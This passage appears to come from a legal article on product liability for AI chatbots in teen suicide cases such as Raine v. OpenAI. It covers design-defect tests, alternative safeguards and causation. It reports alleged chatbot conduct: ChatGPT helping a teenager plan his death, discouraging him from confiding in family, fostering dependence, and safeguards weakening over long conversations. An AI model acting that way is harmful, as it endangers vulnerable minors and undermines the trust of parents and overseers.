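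Under *Soule*, the consumer expectations test still requires everyday experience of the product. The Raines can point out that most American teenagers now use chatbots. A California appeals court decided in 1995 that airbags had become common enough for ordinary consumers to form expectations about them. Another allowed the test in a 1985 case about tampons and toxic shock syndrome. According to *Soule*, that court reasoned that a woman had every right to expect that a seemingly innocuous product would not make her seriously ill. Parents could make a similar argument about a homework assistant.

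OpenAI can cite *Harcourt* in response, since few users know how ChatGPT's memory, training and filters affect a conversation over several months, or how safe it could be. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that AI errors fail the consumer-expectations test if they don't match what consumers expect, and that even the most advanced models often behave in ways consumers don't expect. That argument is incomplete in California, where an unexpected result does not by itself allow a jury to use the test. The families probably have their best chance with ChatGPT's most extreme replies. Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that a chatbot should not help a 16-year-old plan his death, just as they don't need one to tell them that a car should not explode at a stoplight. Without expert testimony, they have much less basis for deciding how much a chatbot should remember or how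 warmly it should write.

As people use chatbots more, judges may be readier to let jurors apply the consumer-expectations test, which could help families who sue. But as people hear more about suicides and delusions linked to chatbots, ordinary consumers may expect less safety, which could hurt those families' cases. Tobriner worried that a product's bad reputation could become a defence in this way. California's second test prevents that, because a product that meets low expectations can still carry more risk than its benefits justify.

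The Raines plead both tests, which protects them from Harcourt's mistake. If the judge allows the consumer-expectations test, they can rely on the conversations, and OpenAI cannot answer with expert evidence on the overall merits of its design. Otherwise, they can use the risk-benefit test, under which OpenAI has the burden of proof once the Raines show that the design caused Adam's death. Zane Shamblin's family also pleaded both tests in a suit filed that November, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

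### Weighing a chatbot's risks and benefits

Wade's sixth factor, the user's awareness of the danger, counted against Susan Calles because she had foreseen almost exactly what happened. A parent may know that teenagers become attached to their phones without knowing that a chatbot could discourage a child from confiding in the family. A parent can also see a lighter on a counter, while dependence on a chatbot can develop in private over months. The Raines say that parents could not see these conversations, that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a safe, helpful tool, and that its occasional messages about crisis hotlines gave a false impression that safeguards were working. OpenAI could reply that overuse of technology is a familiar problem. Under the reasoning in *Calles*, the claim could proceed even if the danger were obvious.

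The benefits to adults count even when the injured person is a child, because Wade's first factor covers the public as a whole. As in *Phillips*, much depends on how the court frames the question. *Barker* refers to the benefits of the "challenged design", so the Raines can argue that adults' use of ChatGPT for translation or programming matters only if a safer design would have made it worse at those tasks. Even a small inconvenience can add up across hundreds of millions of people. The law gives no formula for comparing that inconvenience with a child's death, so jurors would have to use their judgment.

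Some benefits to adults concern safety as well as convenience. A lonely or suicidal adult may find it easier to talk to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, and may do worse if the chatbot abruptly ends the conversation. A change that protects one group may therefore endanger another, as in the doubts about gas flaring up in a child-resistant lighter. In *Barker*, Tobriner gave the example that moving a car's fuel tank might prevent one kind of explosion but make injuries more likely in more common accidents. OpenAI would need evidence that GPT-4o's warmth protected people, and in California it would have to persuade the jury that this and other benefits outweighed the risk.

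Judges often express the negligence version of this comparison as a formula, named after Judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Plaintiffs usually struggle to find reliable values for the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that an AI system's internal risk assessments may supply them, and argues that a design is unreasonable if users can easily get around its safeguards and stronger ones were feasible. The family in *Raine* says OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. If that is correct, OpenAI had an estimate of the danger for individual messages, whereas a cigarette lighter manufacturer has no such estimate for an individual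 child.

Wade's seventh factor may favour the families, since a large developer can buy insurance or charge its paying customers slightly more. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect by making insurance too expensive. The factor is also weak evidence that a design is defective, because a company's ability to pay for an injury does not show that it could have prevented one.

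### One harmful reply among millions

Unlike a lighter, which does much the same thing every time someone pulls the trigger, a language model usually generates its words partly at random, so it can answer the same message safely one time and harmfully the next. If a chatbot gives a million acceptable replies and then encourages a distressed teenager to hurt himself, his family could call that reply a manufacturing defect, which would spare them from having to compare risks and benefits.

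The argument for treating a harmful reply as a manufacturing defect is that it departs from what the developer intended. Tobriner's example of such a defect was the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. Geistfeld's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) warns that the Third Restatement could lead courts to treat harmful replies this way. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate under specified physical conditions, so an airbag that follows the specification has not malfunctioned even if a passenger gets hurt. A chatbot filter's developer, by contrast, intends it to stop harmful content, so every harmful reply that gets past it would count as a malfunction, and the developer would be liable however careful it had been. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalizes developers for adding safety measures.

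But an exploding bottle differs physically from the sound bottles around it, whereas the same chatbot model normally produces both the harmful reply and the many acceptable ones. Every user faces some chance of a bad reply, and the developer's decisions about training, randomness and filters affect that chance. It is therefore more natural to call an excessive failure rate a design defect. A manufacturing defect would be something like a corrupted copy of the model, or a server whose filter a technician had accidentally turned off.

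Treating the problem as one of design would also remove most of the perfection tax, because neither design test demands perfection. Geistfeld prefers the consumer-expectations test and argues that people who have been adequately warned do not expect a filter to catch everything. But under this test, developers could lower consumers' expectations by warning them about failures that the developers could cheaply prevent. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) favours the risk-utility test and concludes that nobody can reasonably demand zero risk from a chatbot company. On that view, a harmful reply that no reasonable precaution would have prevented is neither kind of defect, and the family receives nothing under a design claim.

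*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes a malfunction rule that would make negligence easier for families to prove without treating every bad reply as a manufacturing defect. If a model actively encouraged a user to commit suicide, the family could take its case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. One reason for the rule is that families may struggle to find independent experts, since many specialists have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access to models. The proposal is more modest than the burden shift in *Barker* because the family would still have to persuade the jury.

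*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) argues that a company's decision to use a randomly varying text generator for work as high-stakes as legal research can itself be a design defect. The paper responds to a case in which a lawyer lost his fee after an AI research tool invented quotations. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because people want it to write freely on almost any subject. But a developer could use a fixed response when a user discloses a suicide plan and still allow varied text elsewhere, so the argument is stronger in that situation.

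Neither test sets a failure rate above which a chatbot is defective. A figure such as one harmful reply in a million means little unless the court also knows how many of those replies could have been harmful, since most may be about recipes or spreadsheets. The more useful rate is how often the chatbot fails in conversations about suicide, especially with minors. If one in every thousand of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users mentioned suicide in a given week, a failure rate of 1 per cent in those conversations would affect 7,000 people.

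Even that number would not prove a defect under the risk-utility test, because the court must compare it with the rate a safer design could have achieved. A chatbot with a rate of 1 per cent might be defective if an inexpensive change would have cut the rate to 0.1 per cent, but acceptable if every feasible change would have made the chatbot worse for people in distress. A developer should have to spend more on a small improvement when the harm is more serious.

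The Raines have one relevant set of test results, which OpenAI published when it released a later model, GPT-5, in August 2025. According to the family, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message, but only 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. The results suggest that single messages were a poor way to test a product that encouraged long conversations. They don't establish how often GPT-4o failed in real conversations, which may differ from the tests. Evidence that GPT-5 did better would not prove that OpenAI could have built an equally safe model by May 2024, when it released GPT-4o. The Illinois court rejected similar evidence about BIC's child-resistant lighter, which had not come out until the month of the fire.

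The Raines describe thousands of messages over several months and call Adam's death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". If the records show that ChatGPT failed repeatedly in similar ways, OpenAI will find it hard to attribute the harm to one random bad reply. A family whose child received only one harmful answer would instead have to show, probably from tests or other users' conversations, that the model was prone to giving such answers.

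## What a reasonable alternative design for a chatbot would be

A family that calls a chatbot defective usually has to say what the developer should have built instead. Lighter makers faced one proposal, a mechanism that small children could not work, while chatbot developers face at least seven, ranging from age checks to a complete ban on minors. Developers have tried most of these since the first lawsuits. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that several work less well than the companies' announcements imply. Those results reflect badly on the companies, but they can also weaken families' cases, because a safeguard that would not have helped does not count as a reasonable alternative.

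### What section 2(b) requires

Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement requires the plaintiff to propose a reasonable alternative design. As the article *Restatement Third, Torts* notes, the safer design must have been available at the time of sale, feasible, and able to reduce the kind of harm that occurred. Its expense and any loss of usefulness must not outweigh its benefits. The Restatement's commentary adds that an alternative fails if it introduces new dangers as serious as the old one. The plaintiff doesn't need to build a prototype, since an expert can explain how the design would have worked.

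Henderson and Twerski, the law professors who drafted the section, argue in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that most American courts already required such proof. They apply the requirement to most, but not all, design cases. The commentary leaves room for an exception for very dangerous products with very little use, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A family might compare that toy to a companion app that offers sexual role-play to 12-year-olds, but the comparison would hardly work for a homework assistant.

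Statutes in Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Ohio require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design. Wisconsin's has done so since 2011, although the state's supreme court had earlier rejected section 2(b). In California, Florida, Illinois, Connecticut, Minnesota and New Hampshire, a safer alternative is one of several factors, and a plaintiff can in principle win without proposing one. Under New Jersey's model jury instruction, *Charge 5.40D-1*, a jury could judge some products by consumer expectations, such as a food slicer whose blade kept running after someone removed the guard to clean it.

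Pennsylvania is harder to classify because its two tests for strict liability do not require an alternative design, but the Drug and Device Law Blog (2017), which defence lawyers write, cites state appeals court decisions that require one for negligent design. The *Phillips* rule on intended users may leave some families with only a negligence claim, and they would probably have to prove an alternative design.

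In California, once a family proves that the chatbot's design caused the harm, OpenAI would have to justify that design. The families' lawyers will surely still propose specific safeguards, because jurors find it easier to fault a missing feature than a whole chatbot. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* also ask the court to order safeguards for minors, and a judge would need to know which ones.

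The date of sale is hard to define for software. A lighter leaves the factory once, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it any day. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Adam Raine's last conversation with it was in April 2025. OpenAI would prefer a jury to consider what was feasible at release. The Raines can argue that the company supplied the product again each time their son opened it, which would let them rely on eleven more months of technical progress.

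### Finding out who is a minor

Several of these safeguards depend on age assurance that goes beyond a stated birth date. In January 2026 OpenAI began adding an age prediction system to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how use changes over time and the user's stated age. *Part E* of the Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial calls this method age inference, because it relies on behaviour and needs no document or photograph.

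ChatGPT applies its restrictions for under-18s when its system predicts that a user is a minor or can't predict the user's age with confidence. An adult can remove the restrictions by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. The prediction can change, so an account that has had the adult version for years may lose it.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had classed minors as adults in about 12 per cent of cases. The Decoder, summarizing that report, said about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. At that error rate, about 12 million of them would get the adult version.

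The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, got a worse result. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that the institute's testers used accounts registered to adults and sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to its teen mode, even after the testers wrote repeatedly that they were 13 and one reply discussed what people are like "at 13". If the accounts were new, a system that relies on long-term patterns had little data, so the test may understate its accuracy on older accounts. But a system doesn't need a long record of behaviour to act on a user's statement that she is 13.

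The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that it put some adults in teen mode and that they regarded the selfie check as an invasion of privacy. They have some reason to worry. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had handled for age-related appeals.

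### Counting the errors among 1,000 users

The share of minors that an age check misses means little without the share of adults it mistakes for minors, since a developer could catch every minor by treating everyone as a child. Published tests of face-based age estimation report both figures. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a continuing study at the US standards agency NIST, tested competing algorithms on millions of official photographs.

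These algorithms are often wrong by two or three years, so a cut-off at the legal age works badly. In an Australian government trial, systems from six companies, tested at an age limit of 16, admitted 73 per cent of 15-year-olds and 38 per cent of 13-year-olds, according to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*. They also turned away 14 per cent of 16-year-olds. These averages exclude two poor performers. A company can admit fewer children by adding a margin. To keep out under-18s, for example, it might admit people who look at least 25 and ask everyone else for further proof.

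Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and 100 of them are minors. This is close to ChatGPT's mix if about 100 million of its roughly one billion weekly users are under 18. The table applies NIST's error rates, updated in August 2025, for a strong algorithm from Idemia and a weaker early one from the Czech Technical University (CTU).

| Minimum estimated age | Idemia: minors missed | Idemia: adults stopped | CTU: minors missed | CTU: adults stopped |
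|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.4 | 66 | 14.3 | 62 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 117 | 6.7 | 107 |
| 28 | 0.1 | 171 | 1.6 | 169 |
| 31 | Almost none | 225 | 0.5 | 240 |

At a threshold of 25, the Idemia algorithm stops nearly all the minors, but more than half of the people it stops are adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a modest error rate among adults produces many mistakes. If the chatbot were a professional tool with only 20 minors among its 1,000 users, about 86 per cent of the people stopped would be adults.

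As the age threshold rises, each further increase stops more adults for every additional minor caught. With the CTU algorithm, raising the threshold from 22 to 25 stops about six more adults per additional minor caught, while raising it from 28 to 31 stops about 65. A jury weighing benefits against drawbacks should look at the effect of each increase, because a developer that already has a threshold of 28 has to decide whether raising it further is worthwhile.

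A chatbot's error rates would probably be worse than these. NIST based its rates on photographs taken in immigration offices and did not test disguises or make-up. It also gave every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, so a chatbot with many users in their early twenties would stop more adults than the table shows. Error rates are much worse than average for some groups. At a threshold of 25, the CTU algorithm passed 46 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa but only 3 per cent of boys of that age born in Eastern Europe. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest algorithms in May 2026 had lower average errors and smaller gaps between groups.

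A child mistaken for an adult may be harmed much more than an adult mistaken for a child, especially if the adult only gets a milder chatbot until he proves his age. A developer could therefore defend requiring strong evidence of age for sexual role-play and little or none for help with algebra. Face checks require every adult to show their face. If the company predicts age from behaviour instead, only the adults it flags have to submit a selfie, but it must first analyse every user's habits. Constitutional limits on compulsory age checks may restrict what a court can demand.

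### A separate mode for teenagers

Once a developer knows or suspects that a user is a minor, it can offer a different version of the chatbot. Character Technologies announced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, with stricter limits on romantic content. OpenAI launched a teen mode on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes stronger safeguards on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, break reminders, parental controls and a study mode that guides pupils through a problem without giving them the answer. The mode is a collection of settings and filters added to ChatGPT, which suggests that a developer does not need to train a new model from scratch.

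This is perhaps the families' most attractive proposal, because an adult with a correctly classified account loses nothing. It is less certain whether the proposal would have protected a child. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's teen accounts that summer for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* and repeated the same prompts after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed and some became weaker, so the institute rated it an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

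The institute advocates as well as tests, and it has called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now. It accepts money from the industry, including makers of products it evaluates, though it says it controls its own findings. A comparison before and after a launch also can't separate the effects of the new mode from those of other changes OpenAI made to its models in the same weeks. Still, the results would help OpenAI argue that an earlier teen mode might not have saved a particular child. A family could reply that a reasonable alternative would be a competent version of the feature.

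### Detecting a crisis and telling someone

Software can detect signs of suicidal intent in messages, as OpenAI's moderation system allegedly did in hundreds of messages from Adam Raine. The company must then decide whom, if anyone, to alert. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers looked at conversations in which users planned to harm others, and that it might report imminent threats to the police. It said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Families can cite these reviews as evidence that human review was feasible.

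OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert when the system detects acute distress. According to the Raines' complaint, Adam first told ChatGPT in December 2024 that he found the thought of suicide calming. An alert then would have reached his parents four months before he died.

The alerts performed poorly in the institute's tests. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old on a newly linked account, spent 15 minutes writing about hurting herself, and others did so for up to an hour. More than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts. Four alerts did arrive on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, but Fowler writes that they also failed well after that. An unreliable alert system can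 be worse than none, because a parent who has switched it on may take the absence of alerts as good news.

More sensitive detection of suicide risk would produce more false alarms. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 100,000 users, that would be 150 people. A detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would produce 135 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. These error rates are illustrative, but with so many false alarms, a developer might want a person to check each alarm before contacting a family.

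With human review, strangers read messages that the user thought were private, and teenagers who know this may stop confiding in anyone. Alerting parents can also endanger a child whose distress comes from a violent parent. Sending such cases to a trained counsellor first would reduce that danger, but it would cause some delay and require a large staff.

### Ending or redirecting the conversation

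A chatbot can also refuse to continue, or replace its usual answer with a fixed message and a hotline number. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, which shows that ending a chat was technically easy. But Anthropic instructed the models not to end a conversation when the user might be at risk of self-harm, because that person may need it to continue.

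Under the Restatement's rule about new dangers, OpenAI could cite that choice to oppose any automatic cut-off. The family would reply that the chatbot can stop discussing methods of suicide and still stay in contact until the user has reached a person. This proposal is narrower and would barely affect other adults, though a novelist or a nurse might sometimes get an unwanted hotline number.

Redirection only helps if the chatbot does it reliably. The institute's clinical reviewers identified prompts that needed a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 per cent of its replies to these prompts before the teen mode launched, and in 23 per cent afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. But ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to speak to a trusted adult more often after the launch, and OpenAI could argue that this is better advice than a phone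 number for some of them. In the institute's wider count, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made.

### Limits on romance, memory and human mannerisms

The families say ChatGPT's warmth and memory made their children dependent on it. A developer can limit these features for minors through training, instructions to the model and settings. In January 2026 OpenAI restricted sexual, romantic and violent role-play for users it believed to be under 18. Under its updated rules for minors, the model should also not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can switch off memory.

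Bans on explicit content seem easier to enforce than limits on tone. ChatGPT refused to engage in sexual role-play with the testers, but its answers about friendship did not improve after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to the chatbot too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A filter can recognize a sexual scene from its words, but each sentence in a friendly exchange may look harmless.

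These limits would burden adults the most if the developer applied them to everyone. Some people pay for a companion app because it remembers them and seems affectionate. An assistant could keep the details of a long project but discard what a user says about their moods. A family would do better to propose that kind of selective memory than to object to all memory.

### Session limits

A session limit stops or interrupts the chat after a certain time. Character Technologies' December 2024 changes included a notice after an hour of use, and in late 2025 the company briefly limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day. OpenAI uses break reminders and lets parents set quiet hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. Adam's last conversation took place before dawn, so quiet hours might have blocked it if his parents had linked his account and set them.

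There is much less evidence for reminders than for quiet hours, because a user can dismiss a reminder and carry on. A hard limit on minors' use does not affect adults if the developer identifies their ages correctly. It could harm a teenager who loses access while asking for help, so it would need an exception for emergencies. That exception would depend on accurate crisis detection.

### Whether excluding minors is a design or a different product

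In October 2025, Character Technologies announced that by November 25 it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, who could still use its characters to make things such as stories and videos. Anthropic's terms have required users of its Claude app to be adults. Such a rule is only as effective as its age check, as the testers' adult-registered ChatGPT accounts illustrate.

A developer can object that excluding minors removes customers without improving the chatbot's design, and that the family's real complaint is that the product was offered to teenagers at all. The Restatement's commentary says that a plaintiff normally has to propose an alternative design even when attacking a whole category of product, such as alcohol or above-ground swimming pools. It leaves decisions about banning a category mostly to legislatures.

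Drug companies have successfully made a similar argument. According to the Drug and Device Law Blog, the Supreme Court reasoned in *Bartlett* that a company cannot redesign a simple drug, because a different molecule is a new drug that needs its own federal approval. The Court also held that states cannot require a company to stop selling a drug that regulators have approved. Neither point helps OpenAI much, because it can add an age check without altering the model, and no federal regulator has approved ChatGPT for sale.

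The lighter cases are the families' best support for treating an age check as an alternative design. A child-resistant lighter keeps a three-year-old from making a flame rather than offering a safer way to make one, and courts readily treated it as an alternative design. An age check likewise keeps children out of a chatbot.

The comparison with lighters is weaker here because children can benefit from using a chatbot, while a toddler loses nothing when a lighter won't light. The institute found that 67 per cent of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used chatbots, and many of them learn something from it. A court considering a complete ban on minors' use would have to weigh what they would no longer learn. The case for excluding minors is therefore strongest for a sexual role-play app and weakest for a homework assistant, where a teen mode could preserve most of the benefit.

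### One model with many uses

OpenAI can argue that it is unfair to condemn a general-purpose model for its worst use. People use ChatGPT to write software and plan meals, and each use has its own rare accidents. If every injured person could demand a restriction to prevent one kind of accident, the combined restrictions might ruin the tool for everyone. Hecht raised a similar concern about the nail gun and the sailboat.

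But on the reasoning of *Phillips* and *Barker*, the relevant loss is the usefulness that a particular change would take away. Calling for human help when a teenager discloses a suicide plan would not make ChatGPT less useful to people who use it for recipes. Making the model colder in every conversation would affect far more people, so OpenAI's argument is stronger against that change.

A developer can fairly insist that jurors consider the combined effect of safeguards. A false alarm about suicide and a wrong guess about age are each a small burden, but an adult who repeatedly encounters both may give up on the product or move to a competitor with no safeguards.

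### What a rival's product proves

A working safeguard in a competitor's product is good evidence that the technology exists. The Restatement's commentary treats such products as possible alternatives if they serve a similar purpose at a comparable cost. The date the safeguard became available also matters, as it did for BIC's child-resistant lighter in *Calles*. Character Technologies released its teen model in December 2024, before Adam's death but after GPT-4o's release, so how much that model helps the Raines could depend on when OpenAI "sold" ChatGPT, which is in dispute.

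It also matters how similar the products are. A companion app can end open-ended chat for minors and still offer them stories, but ChatGPT is almost entirely open-ended chat. A rival's announcement of a feature doesn't show how well it works, so the family would need test results, and the rival may not want to hand over unflattering ones.

A developer can be liable even if no competitor offers a safer chatbot. In a 1932 case about tugboats that had no working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution. Chatbot companies therefore could not defend themselves merely by showing that none of them alerted parents in 2024.

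### Safety that weakens in long conversations

OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can degrade over a long conversation, a weakness that testers could have looked for. The timing of this admission is a problem for a negligence claim, because OpenAI published it four months after Adam died. The Raines will want internal documents showing whether OpenAI had tested long conversations before releasing GPT-4o, or had decided not to. A company that encourages people to keep talking has an obvious reason to run such tests. The timing matters less for strict liability in California, where courts can judge a design in hindsight under *Barker*.

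The Raines' allegations suggest an alternative design in which a separate program checks each new message for signs of self-harm, and repeated flags trigger a fixed reply and a human review. Such a program need not become less reliable as a conversation grows. The *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the Raines' lawyers, says that self-harm flags on Adam's account increased tenfold while the chatbot never disengaged. If that is right, the detection kept working, and OpenAI would have needed only to connect it to these responses.

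OpenAI can argue that a flag isn't a diagnosis and that acting on every flag would disturb many users who are in no danger. This is a reasonable objection to acting on a single message, but a weak one when a single account has hundreds of flags.

### Safeguards added after a death

OpenAI introduced nearly all of its safeguards for teenagers after Adam died, and his parents would like to present them to a jury. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents this in most cases. When a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the rule bars the plaintiff from using that measure to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The rule exists because companies might put off repairs if plaintiffs could use them as evidence of fault.

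The rule has exceptions. A plaintiff may use a later measure to prove that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it. OpenAI would therefore take a risk if it told a federal jury that parental alerts were impossible in 2024. It may prefer to concede that they were possible and argue that they would have done little good. Most courts also apply the rule only to the defendant's own repairs, so a family suing OpenAI could cite changes made by Character Technologies.

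California, where the Raines' case is pending, is more favourable to plaintiffs. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code bars later repairs as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" and does not mention defective products. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), a man was hurt when a vehicle went off a canyon road, and he blamed its aluminium gearbox. The maker later switched to a stronger iron one. The state's supreme court let the jury hear about the change because the claim was for strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous part in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to avoid having the repair used as evidence.

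The Raines can therefore try to use the parental controls and age prediction to support their strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence. If Judge Schulman accepted that ChatGPT is a service, they would lose the strict liability claims, and this evidence would lose most of its value.

A change to a chatbot counts as a later repair only in a case about an injury that happened before the change. Evidence of the same safeguard can therefore be inadmissible in one family's federal case, while in another's the safeguard was already part of the product when the injury happened. The table compares the deaths of Adam Raine in April 2025 and Mathias Habib in April 2026.

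| Change | Date | For Adam's death | For Mathias's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's separate teen model | December 2024 | Earlier rival design | Earlier rival design |
| OpenAI's parental controls | September 2025 | Later repair | Already available |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | November 2025 | Rival's later change | Earlier rival design |
| OpenAI's age prediction | From January 2026 | Later repair | Rollout already under way |
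| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Later repair | Later repair |

The Habibs can point to safeguards that OpenAI had already built, so they can easily prove that a safer design was feasible. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023, so unless his account already identified him as a minor, the age-prediction system had more than two years of his behaviour to draw on. But OpenAI can say that by 2026 it had adopted much of what earlier families wanted. The Habibs would then have to show that OpenAI had built those safeguards badly, had not applied them to their son's account, or had left out something else that would have helped him.

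## Warnings, causation and the conduct of children and parents

A family that can describe a safer chatbot must still prove that the lack of a safeguard or warning made a difference to its own child. Companies point to the child's earlier troubles, the rules the child broke and the people who might have stepped in. No chatbot suit over harm to a child has produced a verdict on these questions. The closest guide is the social media litigation, in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable to a young woman in March 2026.

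### Whom a developer has to warn

The maker of a lighter addresses its warning to the adult who buys it, because a three-year-old can't read. A teenager can read a warning about a chatbot but may be too young, or too attached to the chatbot, to act on it. Under the Third Restatement's commentary, a seller may have to warn not only buyers and users but also other people who can reduce the risk, usually a parent when the user is 14.

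A notice in the chat window reaches only the child, but a developer can also reach parents through the app-store description, advertising and linked parental accounts. A company that promotes its chatbot to parents as a homework aid would struggle to argue that it could not have warned them of the risks.

The warning must also describe the danger that caused the harm. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not lead a parent to expect that conversations about chemistry homework might turn to suicide. The developer must also have known of that danger or had reason to know of it. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Seeborg noted in the federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A memo about users who became delusional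 would therefore be weak evidence for a family whose child died by suicide, unless it also covered self-harm.

### Whether a parent would have acted

A missing warning causes harm only if somebody would have acted on it. Florida courts apply this rule strictly. A plaintiff who did not read a product's label loses a failure-to-warn claim, because they would not have read a better label either. A plaintiff who already knew of the danger also loses.

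The defendants in *Garcia* tried to use this rule at the start of the case, arguing that Megan Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son Sewell's technology, used parental restrictions or usually read software warnings. Judge Conway, of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead "a history of heeding warnings". Garcia had alleged that if she had known of the app's dangers, she would have kept Sewell away from it and could have sought more help for him. That was enough at this stage, when the judge had to assume her allegations were true.

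A jury would have wanted more than Garcia's word, since almost any grieving parent would sincerely say the same. The complaint described parents who acted on what they knew. They took Sewell to a therapist, who had not heard about Character.AI and blamed social media. Later they took away his phone, intending to keep it until the end of the school year. These facts make it easier to believe that a warning would have changed what the parents and the therapist did. But Sewell found the phone five days later and messaged the character again, so the company could have argued that even a warned parent might not have been able to stop him.

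Similar evidence got a social-media case to trial. K.G.M., the plaintiff, had not read Instagram's terms of service, and Meta argued that a warning would therefore have made no difference. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl answered that K.G.M. was not asking for a warning buried in the terms; her expert wanted large, prominently placed warnings. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she had learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes* long after her daughter began using the apps, and that she would never have given her a phone had she known earlier. Kuhl left the jury to decide whether a warning would have made a difference.

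In many states, courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant shows otherwise. This "heeding presumption" helps plaintiffs, but a parent who had read about Adam Raine before giving a child ChatGPT would still have to explain what a warning would have added.

### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

Under the Third Restatement, a developer cannot avoid all design claims just by warning everyone. If a maker can reasonably design a danger out of a product, it must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. The Second Restatement gives some support to relying on warnings, because its commentary lets a seller assume that people will read and follow a warning, and treats a product as not defective if it is safe when they do. The Third Restatement rejects that view.

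The Texas Supreme Court took the newer position in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic mounted a 16-inch tyre on a larger rim despite a prominent label warning against it, and the tyre exploded. He still won, because the manufacturer could have used a safer design that its competitors had already adopted. A safer tyre protects people even when they get distracted, forget a warning or take chances.

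This reasoning is stronger for a child in crisis, who may be the person least able to follow a warning. A developer can use a pop-up to tell users that a chatbot is not a therapist at almost no cost, but a lonely 15-year-old can dismiss it in a second. If the developer could cheaply have sent the conversation to a human reviewer, the pop-up would not excuse the failure to do so. Warnings are more useful for dangers that remain after the developer has made the reasonable changes, such as the chance that a good crisis detector will miss an ambiguous message.

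### The two steps of causation

To prove causation, a family must usually first show that the child would not have suffered the harm "but for" the defect. In a design case, the jury compares what happened with what would have happened if the same child had used the same chatbot with the missing safeguard added, rather than no chatbot at all. The Raines, for example, might argue that an alert in December 2024 would have led them to get Adam treatment that saved his life.

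California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial factor. It need not be the only cause, according to an attorney analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026). If a teenager's depression and a chatbot's encouragement were both necessary for a death, each is a cause. But if the teenager would have died at the same time without the encouragement, the encouragement normally isn't a cause.

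The second step is proximate cause, which limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the wrong. Suppose a teenager stays up late talking to a chatbot, misses the school bus the next morning and is hit by a car while walking. The chatbot's addictive design may be a but-for cause of the accident, but few judges would hold the developer liable for it. A suicide after months of conversation about suicide is much more foreseeable, but an older rule about deliberate acts makes it difficult to establish liability.

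### When a suicide breaks the chain

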